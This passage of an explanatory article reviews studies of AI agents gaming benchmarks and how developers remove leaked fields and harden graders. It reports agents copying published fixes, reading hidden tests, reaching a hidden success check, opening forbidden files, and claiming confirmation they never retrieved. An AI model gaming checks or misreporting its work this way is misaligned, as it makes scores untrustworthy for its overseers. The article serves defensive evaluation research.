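Shao and colleagues tested HackDetect on 53 hand-labeled runs. It found 29 of the 38 runs in which an agent had copied a published solution, and wrongly flagged two of the 12 in which the agent had worked out the answer. It is therefore more likely to undercount this kind of copying than to overcount it.

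If a suitable comparison exists, HackDetect also measures how much the shortcut raised the score:

*G* = *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended)

*S*(exploit) is the score with the shortcut and *S*(intended) is the score on the same task without it. In one example, a program had to work out which variables in a dataset caused which others. The software that generated the data always put the columns for causes before the columns for their effects. A program that used this column order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it, so *G* = 0.639 − 0.018 = 0.621. Shao and colleagues constructed this case to test their method, so it doesn't show how often agents find such patterns.

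The five reported gaps range from 0.45 to 1.00. The largest comes from a benchmark where an agent read a book chapter, submitted no summary, and still received full marks. The smallest is the difference between runs on science problems that closely matched the source paper, which averaged 0.850, and the remaining runs, which averaged 0.403. If the agents chose whether to look for the paper, the two groups may also differ in other ways. None of the five gaps is an average for a whole benchmark, and all come from cases where someone had a score to compare.

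### What 2,385 records contained

Shao and colleagues applied HackDetect to 2,385 records from 15 benchmarks. Two benchmarks stand out, but their similar percentages measure different things.

HackDetect found misleading scores in 331 of 494 passing runs (67.0%) on Frontier Science, a set of research problems. In most of these, the agent had found the paper behind the problem and copied its solution. There were 960 runs in total, so misleading passes made up about a third of all runs.

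On AutoLab, which tests research and engineering skills, 24 of 36 tasks (66.7%) had an exposure, but the agent did not always use it. One task asked for a fast program to combine two tables, and the agent wrote a genuine one, ignoring the expected results in a readable folder. The AutoLab figure therefore measures exposure rather than use, as does the 41% of environments in the Avalon-M1 audit that leaked some form of the reference.

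Across the other benchmarks, HackDetect flagged 76 of 1,855 records, or about 4%. Even that may overstate how common the problem was, because the researchers had preselected suspicious runs for five of those benchmarks.

### Passes that agents didn't earn

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks for *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, a September study from the AI company Scale AI. They call a pass unearned if the agent didn't demonstrate the intended ability. They call an unearned pass a violation only if there is also evidence of a concrete way of bypassing the evaluation, a deliberate choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade.

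In one violation, the user had revealed the first six characters of a puzzle's right answer, and the agent made up a constant that produced an answer beginning with those characters. In an unearned pass that was not a violation, an agent retrieved only the opening words of an article but claimed that the article confirmed its answer. The agent may have invented the confirmation, but there was no evidence that it passed because of that claim.

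HackDetect doesn't require intent, so it can count a score as misleading even if the agent did nothing dishonest. The stricter definition of a violation should generally give lower rates for the same runs. Even so, Luo and colleagues found very high rates for some models on SWE-bench Pro:

| Model | Tasks attempted | Tasks passed | Passed with a violation | Violation rate in the study's comparison |
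|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 66 | 22 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 2 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 71 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 0 | 0% |

The last column covers only tasks that the compared models had passed, so its values differ slightly from rates calculated from the other columns. Fable 5.1 passed 36 tasks and Fable 5 passed 52, so Fable 5.1 did worse by the usual measure. But 32 of Fable 5.1's passes were free of violations, compared with 13 of Fable 5's.

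The drop in violations doesn't necessarily mean the newer models are more honest. Luo and colleagues used runs with different settings for internet access and repository history, and a model can copy a fix only if it has access to it. Opus 4.7 also had three attempts at each task, while the other models in the table had one. A task counted as a violation if any passing attempt involved one, so Opus 4.7 had more chances to be counted. The rise in violations from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 may therefore be larger than the table shows.

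Language models also made these judgments. One judged each run, a second challenged the verdict, and a third settled disagreements. When two of the researchers labeled 39 runs, they agreed on 31, and the automated verdict matched theirs on all 31. That is encouraging for clear cases, but the comparison excludes the eight harder runs on which the researchers disagreed.

### Separating inherited fields from other shortcuts

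These studies classify shortcuts by how they work or what they reveal. None of them records whether a developer chose a field for the task or inherited it, so any division along those lines is approximate:

| Result | Closest to an inherited field or schema | Other shortcuts | Separate rate for the closest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchJack | Leftover identifiers, unenforced tool schemas | Forged test results, loose text matching | None |
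| Command-line audits | Not identified | Fake packages, processes and programs | None |
| Planted hacks in TextArena | Files with the solution or the opponent's prompt | Bugs in the rules, editing the opponent's prompt | 12.7% and 17.5% of attempts, for planted files |
| BaitBench | Entity identifiers | Near-copies, fitting random labels | 82.5% of runs, for planted identifiers |
| HackDetect on Frontier Science | Metadata, parameters and interface details | Published solutions | 5% of passing runs for GPT-5.5, 8% for Kimi K2.6 |
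| Unearned passes | A configuration field that names the fix | Repository history, web searches | None |

BenchJack found a particularly clear example of an inherited field in MLE-bench, which builds its tasks from public datasets on the competition site Kaggle and keeps their original row identifiers. An agent with internet access can use these identifiers to match test rows with published answers. In a related fault, an AgentBench tool schema requires the final answer to be a list of strings, but the grader doesn't enforce this, so it runs a submitted string as code. Wang and colleagues don't count such cases separately.

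In BaitBench, the rate was 82.5% in the task with entity identifiers and 72.5% in the task with near-copies and no identifier, so agents don't need a labeled field to find a shortcut. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the ten-point difference doesn't measure the identifier's effect.

HackDetect comes closest to giving a rate for accidental exposures of this kind. One of its categories covers metadata, parameters and interface details that reveal something the agent was supposed to infer. On Frontier Science, this category accounted for 5.3% of GPT-5.5's passing runs and 8.1% of Kimi K2.6's, while public solutions and other familiar answers accounted for 60.8% and 65.9%. The category also includes details that a designer chose for the present task, so the share from inherited fields could be smaller.

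In one AutoLab task, the agent had to select training examples that would help a model follow instructions. Each example still had a label naming the collection it came from, and those labels showed which examples were about following instructions. Shao and colleagues considered this an exposure but couldn't tell whether it had made the score misleading.

In some cases, an agent could find a public solution either through an inherited field or by searching for it. In SWE-bench Pro, a task's identifier contains the identifier of the public commit on which the task is based. One agent cloned the project's public repository, searched the history for the fix and copied it. It could have used the task's identifier to find the commit, but it searched instead, so the record doesn't show that the field mattered.

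The division also depends on whether repository history counts as part of the inherited interface. Developers copy the history along with the code, so it is inherited in a broad sense, although it is a collection of old files and not a field in a schema. Luo and colleagues recorded use of the history 33 times for Fable 5 and 84 times for GPT-5.6 Sol across the benchmarks they compared. Inheritance is therefore the main source of violations for both models if history is included, but only a few cases remain to examine if it is not.

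The small number of confirmed cases may partly reflect how researchers look for them. Opening a private file, searching a repository's history or visiting an outside website leaves a distinct entry in the log. Luo and colleagues first scan for signs like these, though their judges then read every passing run. On MCP Atlas, where agents work mainly through tools, Luo and colleagues found few violations (at most 3.8% for any model). But if a tool returns an answer in an ordinary reply, the log contains only an ordinary tool call, whether or not the agent copied the answer.

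## Removing inherited fields and testing the repair

A designer can remove a field without first proving that an agent copied it. If the task has no use for the field, removing it usually takes less work than searching thousands of logs for signs of copying. It is harder to find every other copy of the same information and to make sure that honest agents can still do the task.

### Reviewing the order lookup

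For a single task, the review has five steps:

1. List every field and action that reaches the agent. Run a few episodes and record everything the model receives, including tool schemas and error messages, because the environment's code doesn't show what the harness forwards.
2. Write down why the task needs each one.
3. Pass on only those that have a reason.
4. Keep reference answers where none of the agent's tools can reach them.
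5. Repeat the check whenever a shared base class, wrapper, tool or dataset changes.

For the order lookup, the list might look like this:

| Part of the interface | Why the task needs it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `order_id` parameter | Selects the order | Keep |
| `set_service` parameter | No reason | Remove from the schema and the code |
| `order_id` in the record | Confirms that the right record came back | Keep |
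| `dispatched` and `service` | The agent works out the date from them | Keep |
| `staff_notes` | No reason | Remove |
| `expected_answer` | Only the grader needs it | Move to the grader's storage |
| Transit-time tool | Supplies the number of days | Keep |
| Refund and address tools | No reason | Remove |
| Tool for submitting the date | Delivers the answer | Keep, with a fixed reply |
| Error messages | The agent must know that a call failed | Replace with fixed texts |

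The reduced schema for `get_order` has one parameter:

```json
{
  "name": "get_order",
  "description": "Returns an order's dispatch date and shipping service.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

With the last setting, a harness that checks calls against the schema will reject any other parameter. The code behind the tool should have the same limits, in case a harness skips that check:

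```python
def get_order(order_id):
    record = shop.get_order(order_id)
    return {
        "order_id":   record["order_id"],
        "dispatched": record["dispatched"],
        "service":    record["service"],
    }
```

This function lists the fields to keep. If it deleted `staff_notes` and `expected_answer` instead, any field the shop added later would reach the agent.

The fourth step matters even after the record is clean, because the expected date is still in the shop's database, where another tool or a shell command might find it. Zarov and colleagues keep reference answers on a server outside the sandbox and copy hidden tests in only when they grade a submission. Their agents have administrator rights and can rewrite almost any file in the sandbox, so the server also checks whether the compiler or the graded inputs have changed. In the order lookup, the grader needs its own copy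 of the dispatch date and service, so changes to the live order can't affect the right answer.

A short program can do much of the fifth step by calling each tool and comparing the returned field names with the approved list. It would miss new content in an old field, such as "economy, due 17 March" if staff started writing that under `service`.

### Removing a field

A researcher can test whether a field affects an agent's performance by running the same tasks with and without it. If the agent scores 95% with the original record and 60% without `expected_answer`, the field accounts for 35 points of that agent's score.

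An unchanged score is harder to interpret. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to extract certain identifiers from a 50 MB log. OpenAI's o3 listed the folder, noticed a metadata file that the instructions didn't mention, and copied the answers from it in two tool calls, while the honest route takes about eight. When Thaman removed the metadata folder, the same agent solved the task honestly. Comparing scores alone would have shown no effect, although the agent had used the file. Comparing the number and type of tool calls as well would have revealed it.

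Removal can also miss two fields that carry the same information. Suppose the reply to a first submission also contains the expected date, the agent may submit again, and it copies the date from whichever place still has it:

| `expected_answer` in the record | Expected date in the reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 95% |
| Removed | Present | 95% |
| Present | Removed | 95% |
| Removed | Removed | 60% |

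If two fields carry the same information, removing one at a time can make it seem that neither matters. Testing every combination of ten suspect fields would avoid this but take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of the interface. Removing all ten and then restoring each one by itself takes only 12, including the original. This finds every field that raises the score by itself, but not fields that help only in combination, such as an encrypted date and its key.

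A lower score doesn't prove that the agent was cheating, since removing the dispatch date would lower it too. A trained network's score may also drop because the changed input is unfamiliar. The robot arm's network, for example, takes 39 numbers, so a researcher has to replace a removed number with something else, such as zero, which may never have appeared in that position during training.

### Scrambling a field between episodes

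Scrambling partly avoids that problem. The researcher replaces the field's value in each episode with one from another episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. The values still look realistic but no longer match the task.

Suppose an agent copies `expected_answer` in a fraction *c* of episodes, and a scrambled date happens to be right with probability *m*. If copying always gave the right answer before, scrambling lowers the score by

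*c*(1 − *m*)

If the agent copies the field in 30% of episodes and one scrambled date in ten is right by chance, the score falls by 27 points. The formula assumes the agent copies wrong dates as readily as right ones. If the agent checks the field against its own calculation, the test underestimates how much it relied on the field.

Scrambling one field also leaves any copy of it elsewhere intact, and it has no effect on a field that has the same value in every episode. It can't test an extra permission such as `set_service` either, because a permission has no value to swap.

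The change must also affect whatever the agent relies on. In the Avalon-M1 environment where an agent stored gcc's outputs in a table, the grader already tested submissions on altered versions of the sample programs, but it only renamed variables and changed the spacing. The agent's table lookup ignored both changes and matched all 518 altered programs. When the developers rewrote constants and added redundant parentheses and empty statements, the lookup missed 98.6% of the programs. They consider generating new programs for every build the complete fix.

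### Running agents that do no work

A trivial agent, which follows a fixed rule such as always giving the same answer, submitting nothing or refusing every task, should score close to zero. Zarov and colleagues found 16 environments where such agents scored too high. In one, agents had to write a graphics driver, and 93% of the visible tests of its compiler expected a failure. The three best submissions scored between 0.71 and 0.76, compared with 0.37 for the best honest driver, and about 80% of each score came from a driver that rejected every program.

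A set of trivial agents can miss a rule that nobody thought to include. One grader asked for verdicts on valid and invalid cryptographic inputs and multiplied the success rates on the two groups. An agent that accepts everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, but one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In a simulation, the coin flipper scored about 12,200 points, eight times as many as a partial reference implementation. The developers' remedies include a measure called Youden's *J*:

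*J* = (share of valid inputs accepted) + (share of invalid inputs rejected) − 1

Both trivial agents now score zero, since 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.

In the order lookup, a useful baseline would be a trivial agent that adds eight days, the economy transit time, to every dispatch date without looking anything up. If 60% of the parcels travel by economy, it scores 60%. The designer could lower this baseline by using equal numbers of parcels for each of several services, or could report how much of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score an agent closes. An agent that scores 80% closes (80 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 50%, of the gap.

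Trivial agents also miss a leak if they don't read the leaking field. A script that submits the latest date in any tool result would cover that case. It passes with the original record by submitting 17 March, but fails with the reduced record because it finds only the dispatch date.

### When a blocked agent finds another way

Agents that lose access to one source of answers may find another. Avalon-M1's developers removed the later commits from the repositories in OpenSWE, one of their collections of programming tasks. A subsequent audit found that agents had downloaded the repository or the fix itself from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions averaged 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. They therefore earned about 87% of the sample's total reward, so training on the sample would mainly have reinforced looking up fixes.

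The developers couldn't always turn off the network because the setup had to download code and packages. They built a filter outside the sandbox that can allow or deny particular sites, paths and types of request, and becomes stricter before the agent's first command. Even a permitted package service can supply the answer. For example, the public service for Go packages offers later versions of the project the agent is supposed to repair, so the filter has to block that project and its copies by name.

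SEAR's developers had the same problem in their own software. In a pilot they later dropped, they tried to hide the simulator's success check from the agents, but their patch covered only the outer wrapper. The inner environment still had the original function, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol both found it as `env.env.check_success()` within a single session. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should test such a barrier by trying to break it, not just by checking that the patch is in place.

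The BenchJack team tested repairs systematically. After the audit, a coding agent patched each benchmark, and BenchJack searched the patched version for new exploits. The original exploits stopped working almost everywhere. But the new search found others, so the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. On some of the rest, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, most tasks remained exploitable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to basic design choices, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process, which a small patch can't undo.

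They repeated the cycle on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, the four benchmarks where the first patch had worked well. Within three rounds, fewer than 10% of tasks were still exploitable on each. BenchJack found no working exploit for WebArena or OSWorld, though a different attacker might. This is good evidence that repeated repair works on benchmarks with a sound basic design, but weaker evidence about benchmarks in general, because the researchers chose these four based on the results of the first patch.

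### Replays, fresh runs and release gates

Luo and colleagues studied the repair of three tasks that agents had exploited in ordinary runs. They replayed the recorded exploit on each repaired task, then had agents attempt the task from scratch.

In a SWE-bench Pro task, an agent copied the fix from the repository's history. The task's settings also contained the fix's identifier, in a field that the harness never used. Deleting that field would have looked like a repair but would not have stopped the copying. Removing the history from the system image stopped it, and agents then solved the task legitimately.

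Another SWE-bench Pro task shows why a replay isn't enough. The first repair blocked the recorded command, so the replay failed as intended. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the image, and one of seven fresh attempts read it. After the researchers deleted that copy, they ran a new set of attempts, in which one passed legitimately and none accessed the hidden test.

A few clean attempts don't rule out a remaining copy. If an agent would find a remaining copy in one attempt out of seven, it would miss it eight times in a row with probability (6/7)⁸, or 29%. It would take 20 attempts to bring that risk below 5%.

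In the third task, agents had to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot, and three models had found the original in different online repositories. Blocking only those addresses would have left others available, so the repair cut off external network access. Each model then had three fresh attempts, and only one of the nine attempts passed. The task was therefore still solvable, but a benchmark with many such repairs would give much lower scores.

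*Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) requires every grader to score honest solutions 1 and scripted cheats 0 before the task is released. The three released tasks share four honest solutions and 40 cheats. Most of the cheats complete the task properly but add one violation, so the grader must give the zero for that violation alone. Each task also has two honest solutions that use different methods, which guards against a grader that accepts only one method.

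Software outside the agent's reach records and digitally signs every command the agent runs, every network request it makes and every forbidden file it opens. The grader reads this record and the final state of the task's services and ignores the agent's transcript, so the agent can't hide what a command did by rewording it.

Like a replay, a scripted cheat is limited because it always tries the same thing. During testing, one new script wrote a secret key backwards into a startup file and got full marks. Ghosh fixed the grader and kept the script, and any changed task must pass all its scripts again before use. Real agents provide a further check. In 127 episodes on eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 took no shortcut that a grader rewarded. But only one of those tasks is among the three released, and Ghosh notes that an agent trained against these graders might still find a weakness.

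Luo and colleagues' method suits an existing benchmark with recorded runs, where auditors can see which routes agents took. For a new task with no runs to study, designers can use a release gate instead. They have to imagine how agents might cheat, but they can catch those cheats before any agent earns a reward.

### Honest work that a repair blocks

An attacker and a fixer working alone could end up with a grader that rejects everything, because such a grader can't be exploited. This happened in an experiment on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had one model attack the grader and then patch it. To save time, they checked each patch with a single reference solution.

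The patches cut the success rate of attacks based on known exploits from 62% to 0%, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 98% to 0%. The patches had blocked a standard function that most honest solutions used but the reference solution did not. After the researchers had a model relax the excessive defenses, 98% of honest attempts passed again and the attacks still failed.

On Terminal Bench, an agent attempted the task after every patch. The success rate of a stronger model's own attacks fell from 39.2% to 16.7%, while honest passes fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, a new check that compared the agent's calculations with a reference stopped a fake result but also rejected a legitimate variation of the method.

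*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* uses a stricter test for patches. A patch has to accept a collection of earlier legitimate solutions, pass a review, and leave the task solvable for an agent that gets no hints. If that agent solves the task and its solution can be replayed, the solution is added to the collection for testing later patches. This should reduce the number of honest methods that a patch blocks by accident, although it can still block one that nobody has tried yet.

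Restrictions that reduce exploits don't always hurt legitimate work. Thaman tested 13 models with a set of restrictions that included less file access, randomized intermediate results and stricter checks. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success only fell from 83.2% to 82.8%. Reduced file access alone cut the exploit rate by 36.9%, to about 4.1%. Task success probably fell so little because the tasks were designed to be solvable without the removed files.

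### Lost context, comparability and upkeep

Restrictions can also remove information that an honest agent would use. Cursor's strict setup deletes a repository's entire history before the agent starts and restores it for grading. Avalon-M1's developers remove only the history after the task's starting point. Both approaches remove the published fix from the repository, but Avalon-M1's leaves the older commits available to the agent.

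Agents tested by NIST, the US standards institute, used the internet mainly to install software and, in cybersecurity tasks, also to consult documentation. NIST therefore runs coding tests offline but lets agents in cybersecurity tests install packages and visit approved sites.

A score can drop after such a restriction both because the model can no longer look up answers and because it has lost legitimate help. NIST cites a Scale AI experiment in which blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered models' performance by about 15%. The models had been looking up answers, but the figure alone doesn't show whether they also lost access to legitimate material.

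Results from before and after a repair aren't directly comparable, and the order of models can change. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bugs in several programming languages, Cursor's Composer 2.5 beat Claude Opus 4.6 Max 79.2% to 76.3% in the standard setup but lost 71.6% to 76.1% in the strict one. Jain recommends that teams describe their setup whenever they report a score. The documentation for SWE-bench Verified didn't specify whether agents should have internet access, so NIST's agents had it while other evaluators ran the benchmark offline. NIST discovered the difference from the other evaluators' transcripts.

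Repairs also need maintenance. In 23 of Avalon-M1's 147 environments, developers had to fix problems such as checks that blocked legitimate programs and limits that hid results from the agent. Sharing repairs between tasks reduces this work. In the KernelBench experiment, the final grader for one task consisted entirely of defenses written for 13 other tasks.

But a shared repair is also inherited, so it can carry a fault from one task to another. In one case, the fixing agent narrowed a shared defense after noticing that it blocked honest solutions, which raised honest passes from 0% to 94%. The next updates from the shared collection restored the broad version, and honest passes fell back to 0%.

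### Telling agents not to use a field

An instruction is much easier to add than a new interface, and it doesn't remove useful access. Its effect depends on the wording. In one of Ghosh's tasks, an agent is told to replace a leaked key and not to open a file containing other services' secrets. Three Claude 5.5 models still opened that file in 11 of 24 episodes. Usually, the agent searched the whole project for remaining copies of the old key, and the search opened every file. Some agents filtered the forbidden file out of the results, apparently believing that this respected the rule.

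Ghosh then added a paragraph that listed the files the agent could search and explained that filtering the output didn't make a search acceptable. Violations fell to 0 of 24 episodes. That is a large effect, but with so few episodes the true rate could still be as high as 14%. The new paragraph did several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show which part helped. General warnings have had less effect elsewhere. In BaitBench, a rule against shortcuts lowered reward hacking by only about six percentage points.

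An instruction can also be too broad. NIST once told agents in a cybersecurity test not to look up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, even though NIST considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. A model that obeyed the rule would have done worse than one that ignored it. NIST now tries to state only the rules it intends to enforce, and recommends checking transcripts for violations or using a model to mark attempts that break the rules as failed.

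The evidence on training is less direct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on Thaman's standard tasks, but their exploit rates rose to 1.8% and 1.2% on harder versions with the same shortcuts. Neither increase is large enough to be conclusive on its own, but the rate rose for all 13 models. Good behavior on easy tasks may therefore not carry over to tasks that take much longer to solve honestly.

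Training can also make exploitation more common. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but only R1-Zero was then trained mainly with reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Their training differed in other ways too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Luo and colleagues counted far fewer violations involving repository history for newer models than for their predecessors, with seven for Claude Fable 5.1 and one for GPT-6 Astra. Training may have contributed to the decrease, as may the differences in access to the history.

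Removing a field works regardless of how a model was trained or how it reads a rule. This matters most during training, when an agent may receive more reward for ignoring an instruction and copying an answer. For the order lookup, there is no reason to leave `expected_answer` in the record and ask the agent to ignore it. Ghosh's key-replacement task, however, has to keep the forbidden file accessible because it tests whether an agent respects a limit.
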